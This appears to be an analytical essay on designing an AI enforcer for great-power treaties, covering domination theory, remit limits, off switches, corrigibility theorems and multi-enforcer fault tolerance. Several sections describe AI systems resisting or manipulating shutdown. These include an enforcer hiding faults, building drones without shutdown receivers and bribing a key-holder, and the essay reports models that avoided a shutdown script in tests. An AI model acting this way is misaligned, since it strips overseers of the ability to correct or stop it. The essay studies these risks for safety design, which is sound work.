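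Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this has to be bad. Luck argues that if domination were always bad, nobody should want God to exist, since even a perfectly good God could interfere at will. Luck also imagines a future in which humanity becomes decadent and prepares to attack every other civilization that might threaten its luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen. Luck would prefer one that could step in, and concludes that people should want to be free, but not so free that nobody can dominate them for the right reasons.

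This suits a joint enforcer well, since its job is to act against its builders. But Luck's reply helps only if the enforcer's reasons are right, and it leaves the parties as subject to the enforcer as before. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

### Whether anyone could meet the republican standard

Simpson argues that Pettit's ideal is impossible. In his example, a slave has three benevolent masters. None of them is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two together could. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated, because he does as he likes only with their joint permission.

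A more realistic example is a young Dalit man, from the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. He has a knife and could fight off one attacker, but not several. Suppose the other villagers have sincerely given up caste prejudice. Only their convictions keep them from attacking him, and by Pettit's standard, that is not enough to make him free.

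Simpson argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who relies on the people to control the state. If citizens can join together to resist a government, they can also join together against any one citizen. If they can't, the government dominates them all. Simpson concludes that nobody can be free without relying on other people's virtue, and that Pettit therefore has to give up the demand for external control.

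The same problem affects an enforcer that the parties can overrule, since A and the enforcer could join forces against B. By Simpson's reasoning, B is dominated even though no single actor is unchecked.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that people who might form a team don't yet have a team's power. Suppose two strangers would each like to attack a woman who jogs in a nearby park, but could do it only together. They can't attack her at will unless each knows what the other wants and they have a plan both can recognise. Because they expect others to join them, democratic citizens may be ready to resist a government that breaks the constitution, but they need not be ready to attack a randomly chosen neighbour. The habits that allow them to resist would also make such an attack harder.

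This is convincing for a large society, but much less so for two great powers and an enforcer. Lovett and Pettit concede that a few masters might find it very easy to organise. A and the enforcer would find it easier still, because the treaty itself requires them to be ready to act together if B breaks it. They would already have the plans, the forces and a way to communicate. They would need only a judgement that B had committed a breach, which the enforcer itself would make.

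Simpson's argument therefore helps supporters of a joint enforcer a little. If every workable arrangement leaves B exposed to somebody, exposure can't be a decisive objection to theirs. But the argument doesn't show that all exposure is equally bad. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, draws on Dorothea Gädeke's view that someone with the power to interfere dominates others only if that power rests on a robust, structural inequality. By that standard, an enforcer that can defeat everyone clearly dominates others, while the strangers in the park do not.

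Niko Kolodny makes a related criticism in *The Pecking Order* (2023), arguing that if any will can dominate and the mere possibility of interference is enough, nobody can escape domination. Pettit's 2026 answer is much like the reply to Simpson. The possibility that some group will one day gain power over a person is different from an existing agent having that power now, as an armed enforcer does.

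Kolodny also offers a different explanation of what is wrong with having a master. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny, 2025), he calls the concern about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other concerns, a wish for protection from invasion and an objection to being someone's social inferior. He thinks that only individual human beings can be superior or inferior to each other. This seems to imply that nobody could be the inferior of an AI enforcer, and that the only remaining concern would be protection from invasion, which is mainly a matter of risk.

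Pettit replies that a slave's main complaint is surely that he is at his master's mercy, not that he ranks below him. If Pettit is right, it makes little difference whether the master is human. Even on Kolodny's view, an enforcer avoids the objection only if no people control it. He describes the state as, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". If a few engineers or one government secretly controlled the enforcer, everyone else would have human superiors again.

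### A dyke, a vending machine and a vague treaty

Simpson rules out relying on social norms for protection, because people have to enforce them, but adds that "perhaps machines may become sources of unintentional protection". This suggests that one could also answer the complaint about subjection by arguing that a mechanism with no discretion has no will for anyone to be subject to. Pettit's theory supports this reply because it holds that only another agent can make a choice unfree, so a mountain may limit where people can travel without dominating them.

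A dyke is the easiest case. Farmers on low ground depend on it completely and face the risk that it will burst. But a dyke can't decide to flood one farm and spare the next, and nobody needs its permission to plant wheat. If someone controls the sluice gates, the farmers are subject to that person, who can choose which farms to flood.

A vending machine follows a simple rule, releasing a drink when a customer pays. It sometimes keeps the money without releasing a drink, and arguing with it doesn't help. Still, it has only a few possible responses and can't single out a customer to charge double. Any discretion belongs to the company that sets the prices.

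However, following set plans isn't always enough. Pettit gives the example of lifeguards with a prepared response to each kind of emergency, such as a swimmer with cramp or one caught in a current. The lifeguards would still dominate the swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

A treaty enforcer could easily end up with this kind of power. Suppose the treaty bans training AI "for military purposes", and China builds a data centre that forecasts the weather but could also plan missile strikes. The enforcer has to decide whether this is a breach. Perfect loyalty to the treaty may not settle the question, since the parties may have chosen a vague phrase because they disagreed about such cases. Two equally faithful enforcers could then give opposite rulings, and China's freedom to use the data centre would depend on which of them was in place.

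Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for decisions like this. The losers should have good reason to think they were unlucky and that the decision didn't depend on the authorities' hostility. An enforcer could partly pass this test by publishing its reasons and applying the same reading to American data centres. But Pettit also wants the people who live under a system to share control over it, and the parties gave up that control when they armed an enforcer they couldn't overrule.

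The parties could reduce the enforcer's discretion with a precise rule, such as shutting down any data centre that uses more than 100 megawatts. A party could then evade the rule by building ten data centres that use 99 megawatts each. Precise rules are easier to evade and go out of date sooner, so the parties would be less subject to the enforcer but also less protected from each other.

Even with a precise rule, a superintelligent enforcer would comply because it wants to, whereas a vending machine follows its rule because it can do nothing else. For the enforcer's will not to matter, its abilities would have to be narrow as well as its remit.

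The replies therefore do different jobs:

| Reply | Risk of misuse | Subjection |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence shows that the enforcer's goals are right | Lowers it | Leaves it unchanged |
| Domination for the right reasons can be acceptable (Luck) | Assumes that it is low | Accepts it as a price worth paying |
| Nobody can meet the republican standard (Simpson) | Leaves it unchanged | Rejects the standard |
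| Only people can be superiors (Kolodny) | Leaves it unchanged | Removes the inferiority, if no people control the enforcer |
| A mechanism has no will | Leaves it unchanged, or raises it if the rules are rigid | Removes it where the mechanism has no discretion |

A party that objects only to the risk of misuse could accept an unstoppable enforcer, given good enough evidence that it would not be misused. If the party also objects to being subject to a power it cannot stop, that evidence would not be enough, unless it expected to be subject to such a power anyway.

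## Designs that limit the enforcer's own power

A party that does not want to live under an enforcer it cannot stop might ask for a less powerful one. The builders could give the enforcer a short list of duties, an expiry date or a fixed number of machines. They could also keep an off switch or give it only short-range weapons.

Some of these limits work only if the enforcer wants to keep to its duties. Others work only if the parties act, for example by cutting off its electricity. Others need nobody's cooperation, such as giving a missile only enough fuel for 500 kilometres so that it cannot fly 5,000, whatever the enforcer wants. If the parties fear that the enforcer's goals are wrong, a limit that depends on those goals gives them little protection.

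### Limits the enforcer applies to itself

Forethought's essay of 26 August 2026 about other star systems describes a narrow remit for AI guardians, which it calls nightwatchmen. A nightwatchman travels with each colony and stops violations before they happen, because punishing offenders afterwards would not work at such distances. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they might then prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the punishing to others.

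The nightwatchman stops colonists from seizing what belongs to others, doing anything that could destroy the universe, or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It also stops any probe that tries to leave without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. People in distant systems can ask it to enforce their trade contracts, and it might also collect taxes for public goods. Otherwise the colonists govern themselves as they like. Enforcement can be loose where little is at stake, since a few tax evaders would do no great harm, but it must prevent every experiment that would destroy the universe.

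"Legitimate authorities" would send the nightwatchmen updates. Every nightwatchman would adopt a new prohibition if everyone voted for it, and would learn to watch for any newly discovered way to destroy the universe. Forethought warns that the code could block moral progress if it is too broad and too hard to change, and that rogue actors could rewrite it if it is too easy to change. The essay leaves open how people would decide on prohibitions.

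All of these limits depend on the nightwatchman to carry them out. A vote changes its behaviour only if it accepts the result, because the colonists have no force to compel it. Forethought therefore makes its support conditional on strong guarantees that the nightwatchman will keep to its narrow remit. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits.

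A narrow remit has some value even before anyone can prove that the enforcer will respect it, because the builders have fewer goals to get right and violations are easier to notice. If an enforcer whose only job is to stop invasions starts closing newspapers, everyone can see that something has gone wrong, but they still need a way to stop it.

If the treaty caps the enforcer's resources at a fixed level, say 1,000 data centres, that will eventually be too few to bind the parties as they build better AI. The treaty could instead cap the enforcer's power at some share of the parties' combined power, so that it could stop either party but not both. Someone would then have to measure everyone's power every year, and the enforcer would be the best-informed candidate for that job.

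### Expiry dates and small footprints

An expiry date looks like a firmer limit. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off after colonists have settled every reachable star system, ideally once the expansion of space has carried the galaxies out of each other's reach. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to another. (It could still contain terrible suffering, which the switched-off nightwatchmen would do nothing to prevent.)

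Two states on the same planet always remain within reach of each other. If the enforcer expires in ten years and A expects to be ahead by then, A only has to wait. B can foresee this, so it has the same reason to attack before the expiry date that it had before signing. An expiry date is safe if the states will no longer need an enforcer by then. Otherwise, the commitment problem returns.

A distant switch-off date might still work for impatient governments. In Fearon's model, each year counts nine tenths as much as the one before, so a loss in ten years counts for about 35% of the same loss today, and a loss in 50 years for about 0.5%. Few governments would start a war over a loss that small. But a 50-year term also leaves the parties under a bad enforcer for up to 50 years, and such an enforcer may not switch itself off when the term ends.

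Some researchers have tried to make AI systems avoid large or irreversible effects on their surroundings. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) mentions this work as a possible complement to other safeguards. The approach is hard to apply to an enforcer because stopping a great power is itself a large effect.

Suppose an enforcer values stopping any breach at 100 and subtracts 1 for every unit of disruption it causes. It will seize an illegal shipment of chips if doing so causes 5 units, but it will let an army cross a border if disabling the army would cause 150. If the builders halve the penalty, the penalty for disabling the army falls to 75 and the enforcer acts, but it will also accept up to 200 units of disruption to stop a trivial breach. Valuing serious breaches more highly helps, and a takeover of the world might cause 10,000 units, so some setting could permit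 enforcement and rule out conquest. But nobody has such a unit for measuring disruption. The builders would also have to choose a baseline to measure it against. If the baseline is the war that would otherwise have happened, keeping the peace may count as the largest disruption.

### How a short list of duties grows

Even an enforcer that respects its remit may need to conduct much broader surveillance than the remit seems to require. For example, if a treaty forbids only the secret training of advanced AI, the enforcer would have to check all 100,000 industrial sites to find ten secret laboratories among them. If its first check wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, it will then inspect about 1,000 of them.

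Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* shows how quickly an enforcer's duties can multiply. Besides keeping the peace between countries and protecting itself from rival AIs and improper shutdown, the system has to prevent genocides and large-scale bioterrorism. Neyman also has it block premature claims to outer space, because a government that signed away a galaxy today would not understand what it was giving up. It must also prevent AI-enforced dictatorship, as a form of permanent lock-in, and underhanded negotiating tactics, such as the United States threatening to publish pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal.

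Each of these has a reason, but a system that decides which threats are fair in a negotiation influences most of diplomacy, even though Neyman intends its role to be "pretty limited".

The duty to protect itself is the hardest to limit, because almost anything could affect the enforcer's future ability to do its job, including a new weapon or the election of a political party that wants to leave the treaty. The treaty's signatories would have to specify that the enforcer must ignore such an election result, and then think of every similar case.

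An enforcer can also stay within its limits while something it built exceeds them. Suppose it keeps to its cap of 1,000 data centres but designs an AI that a friendly company runs on 50,000 more. The parties can extend the cap to anything the enforcer builds or helps to build. They would then have to decide whether it counts as help if the enforcer publishes an idea that somebody else uses.

### Off switches, supplies and renewal votes

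Limits that the enforcer applies to itself depend on its goals, so the parties will want some limits that they carry out themselves. The obvious one is an off switch, but with two parties it is hard to decide who should hold it.

If either party can use the shutdown switch alone, whichever gains an advantage over the other can disable the enforcer. If both have to agree, a bad enforcer needs to win over only one of them, perhaps by ignoring that party's breaches in return for its refusal to agree to a shutdown. If the enforcer is much stronger than both parties, it may be able to disable the switch under either rule.

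Having more parties allows more choices about how many must agree to switch the enforcer off. If there are n keys and switching it off takes k of them, k defectors can disable a good enforcer, while a bad one stays on if it wins over n − k + 1 key-holders.

| Keys in total | Keys needed | Defectors who can disable a good enforcer | Allies a bad enforcer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
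| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last two columns always add up to n + 1, so making the switch safer against defectors makes it weaker against a bad enforcer by the same amount. Two keys allow no middle setting, but with nine, a majority rule gives decent protection against both, provided great powers accept that smaller states can outvote them and nobody can buy five votes cheaply.

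Delaying the shutdown could reduce the problem. If one party's key shut the enforcer down over 60 days, the other party would have time to prepare its defences, but a bad enforcer would also have those 60 days to act.

Control over supplies works much like the one-key switch. If A makes the enforcer's chips and B provides its electricity, either can stop it alone. Stockpiles delay the effect, since an enforcer with a year's worth of spare parts can do without its suppliers for a year. Neyman suggests that the night watchman could earn its own money in the world economy. That would weaken this check further, because the night watchman could buy what the parties refused to give it.

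Renewal votes give the parties scheduled chances to shut the enforcer down. If the enforcer's mandate lapses unless both parties renew it, either can end it by voting no, and a party that has pulled ahead probably will. If the mandate continues unless both vote to end it, a bad enforcer needs the support of only one party to stay in power. A reader's comment on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* makes a related point about how the arrangement ends. War is the last resort in negotiations today. If the enforcer has banned war, bargaining over its replacement depends on what happens when talks fail, and the parties would have to settle that in advance.

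If the enforcer is strong enough to resist all these checks successfully, they work only if it doesn't resist. An off switch that works only because the enforcer allows it is another limit that the enforcer applies to itself. So the parties would need to build an agent that leaves its off switch alone, which has proved surprisingly difficult even in theory.

### Why an agent might resist the switch, or seek it

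In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied the problem in a simple model where an agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They wanted the agent to shut down if someone pressed the button, but not to try to prevent or cause the press. Any agents it built should also obey the button, and otherwise it should do its job well.

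The first difficulty is deciding how much the enforcer should value being shut down. Suppose the enforcer values continued operation at 10 and there is a 50% chance that the parties will press the shutdown button. It can cut this chance to 10% by hiding a fault or raise it to 90% by provoking the parties. Either manipulation takes effort, which reduces the value of continued operation to 9. The table gives the enforcer's expected value for each choice.

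| Value of being shut down | Leave the button alone | Hide the fault | Provoke the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **7.0** | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | **15.0** | 10.1 | 18.9 |

An enforcer leaves its shutdown button alone only when it values shutdown and continued operation about equally. If it values shutdown less, it hides the fault, and if it values shutdown more, it causes trouble in order to be shut down. The builders would struggle to keep the two values equal, because the value of continued operation changes whenever the enforcer has good or bad luck.

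Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, suggested a correction that updates automatically. If someone presses the button, the agent receives a bonus equal to the value it would have expected if no one had pressed it, minus the value it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore gains nothing from the kinds of manipulation in the table. Soares and colleagues proved this for their model, but also found two ways the corrected agent still goes wrong.

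The first problem is that the enforcer may build machines that keep running after it shuts down. Suppose it is writing software for 10,000 patrol drones, and a shutdown receiver would make each drone slightly less efficient. Because the bonus fully compensates the enforcer for whatever goes wrong after the parties press the shutdown button, it will leave out the receivers to avoid even that small loss. When the parties press the button, the enforcer stops but the drones keep flying. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) reports the same failure in another version of the correction. *Human Control* (2023) therefore defines shutdown to include every subagent as well as the original system, which is what the parties to a treaty would want.

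The second problem is that the agent can have a reason to cause its own shutdown. For example, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10. Its compensation for a press equals what it gets when nobody presses, so it expects 10 either way and builds the arm. An enforcer of this type might arrange to be shut down whenever events went badly, which is when the weaker party most needs it.

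In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved more general results, which do not require the agent to maximize a single quantity. The first theorem is that, under six fairly mild conditions, an agent that prefers staying on will try to prevent the button press, and one that prefers being off will try to cause it. The conditions include thinking one step ahead, having consistent preferences, and not caring about tampering with the button for its own sake.

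This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference between being on and off, but Thornley's second theorem shows why a useful agent will rarely be so neutral. Suppose an agent discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. It could discover from 0 to 5 facts in a short life and from 0 to 5 in a long one, which makes 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. If the agent can compare every pair of options, it can be neutral about at most 6 of the 36. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to tamper with the button.

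The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to avoid being switched off, if it prefers to keep running. Suppose an agent would give up 1 unit this year to gain 3 next year, and would rather be running next year than switched off. It will then also give up that 1 unit to avoid being switched off. This is awkward for a joint enforcer, because the parties want it to distinguish serious breaches from trivial ones and to protect the treaty for decades.

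### What researchers have answered

The theorems do not rule out a safe switch. Thornley treats each of their conditions as something that could be given up, since an agent that violates one might leave the button alone. One candidate is the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of options. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds to have preferences only between lives of the same length. The agents chose almost at random between lengths, and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

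Thorstad objects that this randomness sacrifices value, since such an agent doesn't favour a long life that yields a thousand coins over a short one that yields one. The randomness may do more harm in a joint enforcer. If A prepares a missile strike on the enforcer's data centres, an enforcer with no preference about how long it lasts has no reason of its own to stop the strike, and B loses its protection. The parties want the enforcer to survive attacks but accept authorised shutdowns, so it must be able to distinguish the two, even though A will try to make an attack look authorised.

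Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show that catastrophe is likely. An AI might prefer to keep running until people ask it to stop, just as a dog wants to keep something it found in the street but drops it when told to. The request is evidence that people expect something bad to happen, and an AI that cares about their preferences also has a direct reason to comply. Thorstad points to tests in which clear instructions made a large difference. OpenAI o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs so that they could finish maths problems. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% or less in the OpenAI models but only to 72% in Grok 4. Other researchers found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

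This works well for an AI with one owner who wants it to be safe, but less well for an enforcer shared by rivals. If one of them asks the enforcer to shut down, the request may be evidence that the enforcer is about to cause a catastrophe or that the rival is about to break the treaty. The enforcer has to judge which, and a misaligned one will conclude that the rival is about to break the treaty, because that justifies staying on.

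Related work makes the agent unsure about what people want, so it treats their use of the switch as information about their wishes. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), this approach depends on the agent already trying to serve human goals, which is itself an unsolved problem. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) found that when people and the AI each know things the other doesn't, giving either side more information can make the AI defer less. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a method that could apply to any goal and meets four of the five requirements Soares and colleagues set, with an extension for the requirement about successors.

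Another approach puts obedience above everything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) looks for an agent that always has a better option than blocking a shutdown order. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that one solution with this kind of strict ranking also needs surroundings that can cope with the system stopping and reach a safe state. That condition is easier to meet for a coffee machine than for a joint enforcer, because shutting down the enforcer leaves two armed rivals who could not trust each other without it.

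Conitzer makes being shut down the AI's main goal, an idea Goldstein and Robinson (2024) had also defended in *Shutdown seeking AI*. The AI sits inside a deliberately weak inner barrier, with a shutdown button just outside it and a much stronger barrier beyond. As long as the AI cannot reach the button, it does useful work as its second choice. If it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, it breaks through the inner barrier and switches itself off.

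This is an ingenious way to test a new system, but it has an obvious problem as a design for an enforcer, because A could offer to press the button for it. Conitzer also worries about people becoming dependent on an AI that works well for years and then finds a way out. Two rivals that had disarmed because they trusted the enforcer might suddenly find it gone.

### What geography and materials can do

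Physical limits, such as the spikes and islands in Hurwicz's examples, don't depend on the enforcer's goals or on agreement between the parties, but each one makes enforcement less effective.

Limiting how quickly the enforcer can use force gives the parties time to resist if it turns on them. Suppose the enforcer can disable at most 5% of a party's forces each month. It would need 20 months to take over a whole country, long enough for the parties to notice and unite. But if one party can defeat another in three months, the enforcer will have disabled only 15% of the attacker's forces by the end of the war. The enforcer has to work faster than a breach but slower than the parties' joint response. Both are possible only if a breach takes longer than organising a response, which is less likely when AI speeds up war.

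An enforcer can also be limited to local force. Guards at a data centre can shut it down quickly but cannot conquer anything. They are useless against a secret laboratory 1,000 kilometres away, so they suit treaties that cover large, known sites. If the enforcer needs guards at every site, the many local forces add up to a global one, particularly if a single AI directs them all.

Making the enforcer depend on materials it cannot produce limits how long it can fight its builders. But it also gives whoever produces those materials power over the enforcer, and a party planning a breach has reason to attack their mines or factories. A superintelligent enforcer might also find a substitute, and the parties would be assuming that none exists because they could not think of one.

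Purely defensive equipment, such as missile interceptors, seems the most attractive because it could stop many attacks without threatening anyone's cities. But interceptors can't close a forbidden laboratory or punish a party that has already gained from cheating. If they protect only one side, they also help it attack, since it can strike without fearing retaliation. A biased enforcer could let A win by failing to intercept A's missiles.

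### Baruch, Clark and Sohn, and Schelling

Governments and scholars faced many of these choices after 1945, when they considered an international body strong enough to control nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946, reprinted by Atomic Archive). It would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium and thorium.

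The plan built on the American government's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which favoured giving the agency only the dangerous activities and leaving everyone else as much freedom as possible. This early version of a narrow remit also made inspection simpler. If only the agency may run dangerous plants, anyone else seen running one is breaking the rules, and inspectors don't have to guess at the owner's intentions.

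But Baruch conceded that the line between dangerous and harmless activities was "not hard and fast" and would have to move with new discoveries. The Authority was to lead the world in atomic knowledge and have the sole right to research atomic explosives, because only the best-informed agency could tell where the line lay. It would therefore have had great influence over the scope of its own powers. Neyman's night watchman needs to stay ahead of rival AIs for much the same reason.

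Baruch also considered physical limits. Plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world. He warned that the public overestimated denaturing, the treatment of nuclear material to make it harder to use in a bomb. He thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Because the warning time was so short, Baruch wanted no veto to protect states that broke their atomic promises, since "the bomb does not wait upon debate". Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a punishment, so a violator could escape it by holding a veto or having an ally that did. Time's *International: Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called his proposal "unrealistic".

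The Soviet Union responded by proposing to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith (1946). The order of steps mattered because Baruch's plan, which failed, called for disposing of American bombs only after a system of control was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the United States still had the weapon. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the matter closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

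The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn went further in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). They proposed that all nations disarm, keeping only police, and that the United Nations maintain a standing Peace Force of 200,000 to 600,000 volunteers, mainly from smaller countries. The General Assembly would set the exact number each year. Outsiders would apply this cap, and human soldiers are easy enough to count. But how much the cap limits the force's power depends on how well armed other countries are. A force of 600,000 could not have restrained a superpower with the army it had in 1958, but nations with only police might have found it impossible to resist.

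Schelling (1963), in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force*, asked how such a force would deal with the large industrial powers after disarmament. He did not expect much success in finding an ideal strategy, since it was hard enough to find one for the United States or the Soviet Union. He left open how much independence the force should have, and whether a distrustful political authority would appoint several generals to command on alternate days, as the Romans did when Hannibal invaded. Alternating commanders makes both staging a coup and fighting a war harder.

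Schelling also considered stationing the force inside the large industrial countries. Troops near a country's factories could occupy them quickly if the country started to rearm, but the country could also surround the troops quickly. Because the two sides are so close, whoever moves first has a large advantage, and each has reason to worry that the other is about to move.

These plans might partly escape the trade-off because an enforcer can be powerful in one area and weak in others. An authority that controlled all the world's uranium could prevent nuclear war without being able to run any country, since most of life doesn't depend on uranium. For an AI treaty, the natural candidate for a similarly narrow power is control over large data centres, which would let an enforcer bind either party without an army. But computing power is useful for almost everything. Once a country's factories,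 hospitals and armed forces run on AI, an enforcer that can close its data centres can bring the whole country to a halt, and the parties may have no working computers left with which to stop the enforcer.

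## Several enforcers: protection against faults

The parties could build several enforcers instead of weakening one, and let them use force only when enough of them agree. If one malfunctions or misreads the treaty, the others outvote it. Unlike the guards in Hurwicz's circle, the majority only has to ignore a faulty member, not punish it.

Enforcers might go wrong by accident or by conspiring with each other. Accidents are the simpler case. Engineers have worked on them for decades because an aircraft or a missile-defence system has to keep running when one of its computers breaks.

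### Why three enforcers cannot outvote one liar

Three computers may not be enough to outvote a broken one among them, because the broken one can send different messages to the other two. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the computers as generals camped around an enemy city, who communicate only by messenger and some of whom may be traitors. When the commander sends an order to his lieutenants, all the loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

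Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, one north of the city and one south. The northern lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the southern one tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the southern lieutenant is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and the northern lieutenant can't tell which. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. If the southern lieutenant did receive an order to retreat, he has to retreat for the same reason. A traitorous commander can therefore send one into battle while the other retreats.

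The same could happen to three AI enforcers. A faulty one might report a missile launch to one healthy enforcer and no launch to the other, and the first healthy enforcer would then attack alone.

A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, and then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and follows them. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all compare the same three versions, so they make the same decision.

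In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors. Six generals, for example, are too few to tolerate two. If six were enough, three generals could tolerate one traitor by each playing the parts of two of the six, because the traitor would control only two parts. But three generals cannot tolerate a traitor. Seven generals are enough to tolerate two, although the method of Lamport and colleagues takes 156 messages to settle one order.

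Lying is so effective here because nobody can prove what anyone else said. Unforgeable signatures provide that proof. If the two lieutenants show each other their signed orders, they can both see that the commander signed both "attack" and "retreat", and apply the same rule, such as retreating when in doubt. With signatures, loyal generals can agree on an order however many traitors there are.

But they might agree on the wrong order. If enforcers vote on what they have observed, the honest ones still have to outnumber the faulty ones, so tolerating f faults takes 2f + 1 members. With signatures, seven enforcers could tolerate three faults instead of two.

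### What the theorem takes for granted

Byzantine fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working correctly when some of its parts behave arbitrarily or maliciously. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes applying it to AI, treating unreliable or corrupt AI systems as the faulty parts. The mathematics still applies, but only under the same assumptions.

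Some of these assumptions are ordinary engineering requirements. Every message has to arrive, and the receiver has to know who sent it and notice if an expected message is missing. The assumption that is hard to justify is a known limit on the number of faulty members. The theorem guarantees agreement among seven enforcers if no more than two are faulty, but it gives the parties no reason to believe that this condition holds.

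Voting also works best if all the healthy enforcers reach the same answer from the same evidence, which a vaguely worded treaty can't ensure. If five healthy enforcers split three to two over a case like the Chinese weather-forecasting centre, the two faulty ones decide the outcome. Lamport and colleagues accept this because, when loyal generals are almost evenly divided, neither decision could be called bad, but a country that loses its data centre this way might consider the decision bad.

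The evidence can be wrong too. The generals' procedure ensures only that the enforcers all use the same reading, so if all seven rely on one satellite that wrongly reports a rocket test as an attack, they will agree on the false report. For missile defence, Lamport and colleagues recommend several radars as well as several computers.

The vote also has to control the weapons. If each enforcer has its own missiles, a faulty enforcer can fire them without the others' approval. The builders could instead make every launcher require signed approval from five of the seven enforcers. A wrongful strike would then require five faulty enforcers, although three could block a justified strike. All seven would also depend on the launchers' control software, and a flaw in it could defeat the whole arrangement.

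### The price of a shared flaw

Suppose seven enforcers can tolerate two faults, and each has a 5% chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the chance that exactly k of the seven are faulty is

(number of ways to choose k from 7) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁷⁻ᵏ.

This comes to about a 70% chance of no faults, 26% of one and 4% of two. The chance of three or more, when the guarantee no longer holds, is about 0.4%. That is about 13 times lower than the 5% chance that a single enforcer would fail.

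Now suppose that a tenth of each enforcer's risk comes from something they all share, such as a bug in the same software library. There is then a 0.5% chance that all seven fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Each enforcer also has a 4.5% chance of failing for reasons of its own. If c is the chance of a shared failure, the group fails with probability

c + (1 − c) × (chance that too many fail separately).

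| Enforcers | Faults tolerated | All risk independent | A tenth shared | Half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 13 | 4 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

If half the risk is shared, the group will fail at least 2.5% of the time however many enforcers it has, so going from seven to 13 achieves almost nothing. Signatures let seven enforcers tolerate three faults, which reduces the independent risk from 0.4% to 0.02%, but with half the risk shared the group still fails 2.5% of the time.

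Having several enforcers still helps in every column. Even with half the risk shared, seven enforcers fail about half as often as one. But how much they help depends mostly on how much of the risk is shared, which the parties would have to estimate from experience with other systems.

### Programs written separately

Hardware gives reason for optimism about using several enforcers, because physical parts wear out at different times and a spare usually works when the original fails. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same doesn't immediately follow for software, where the faults are design mistakes. Two programmers may make the same mistake.

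Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities separately write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

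The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst got more than 99% of the cases right. But on 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, when about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Several programmers, for example, forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just when it is zero. The programmer with the most real-time experience made several of the same mistakes as others.

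Knight and Leveson showed that people who never speak to each other can still go wrong on the same parts of a problem, because some parts are hard for everyone. They warned that their result came from one small problem and did not show that having several versions of a program is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program good enough to test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different.

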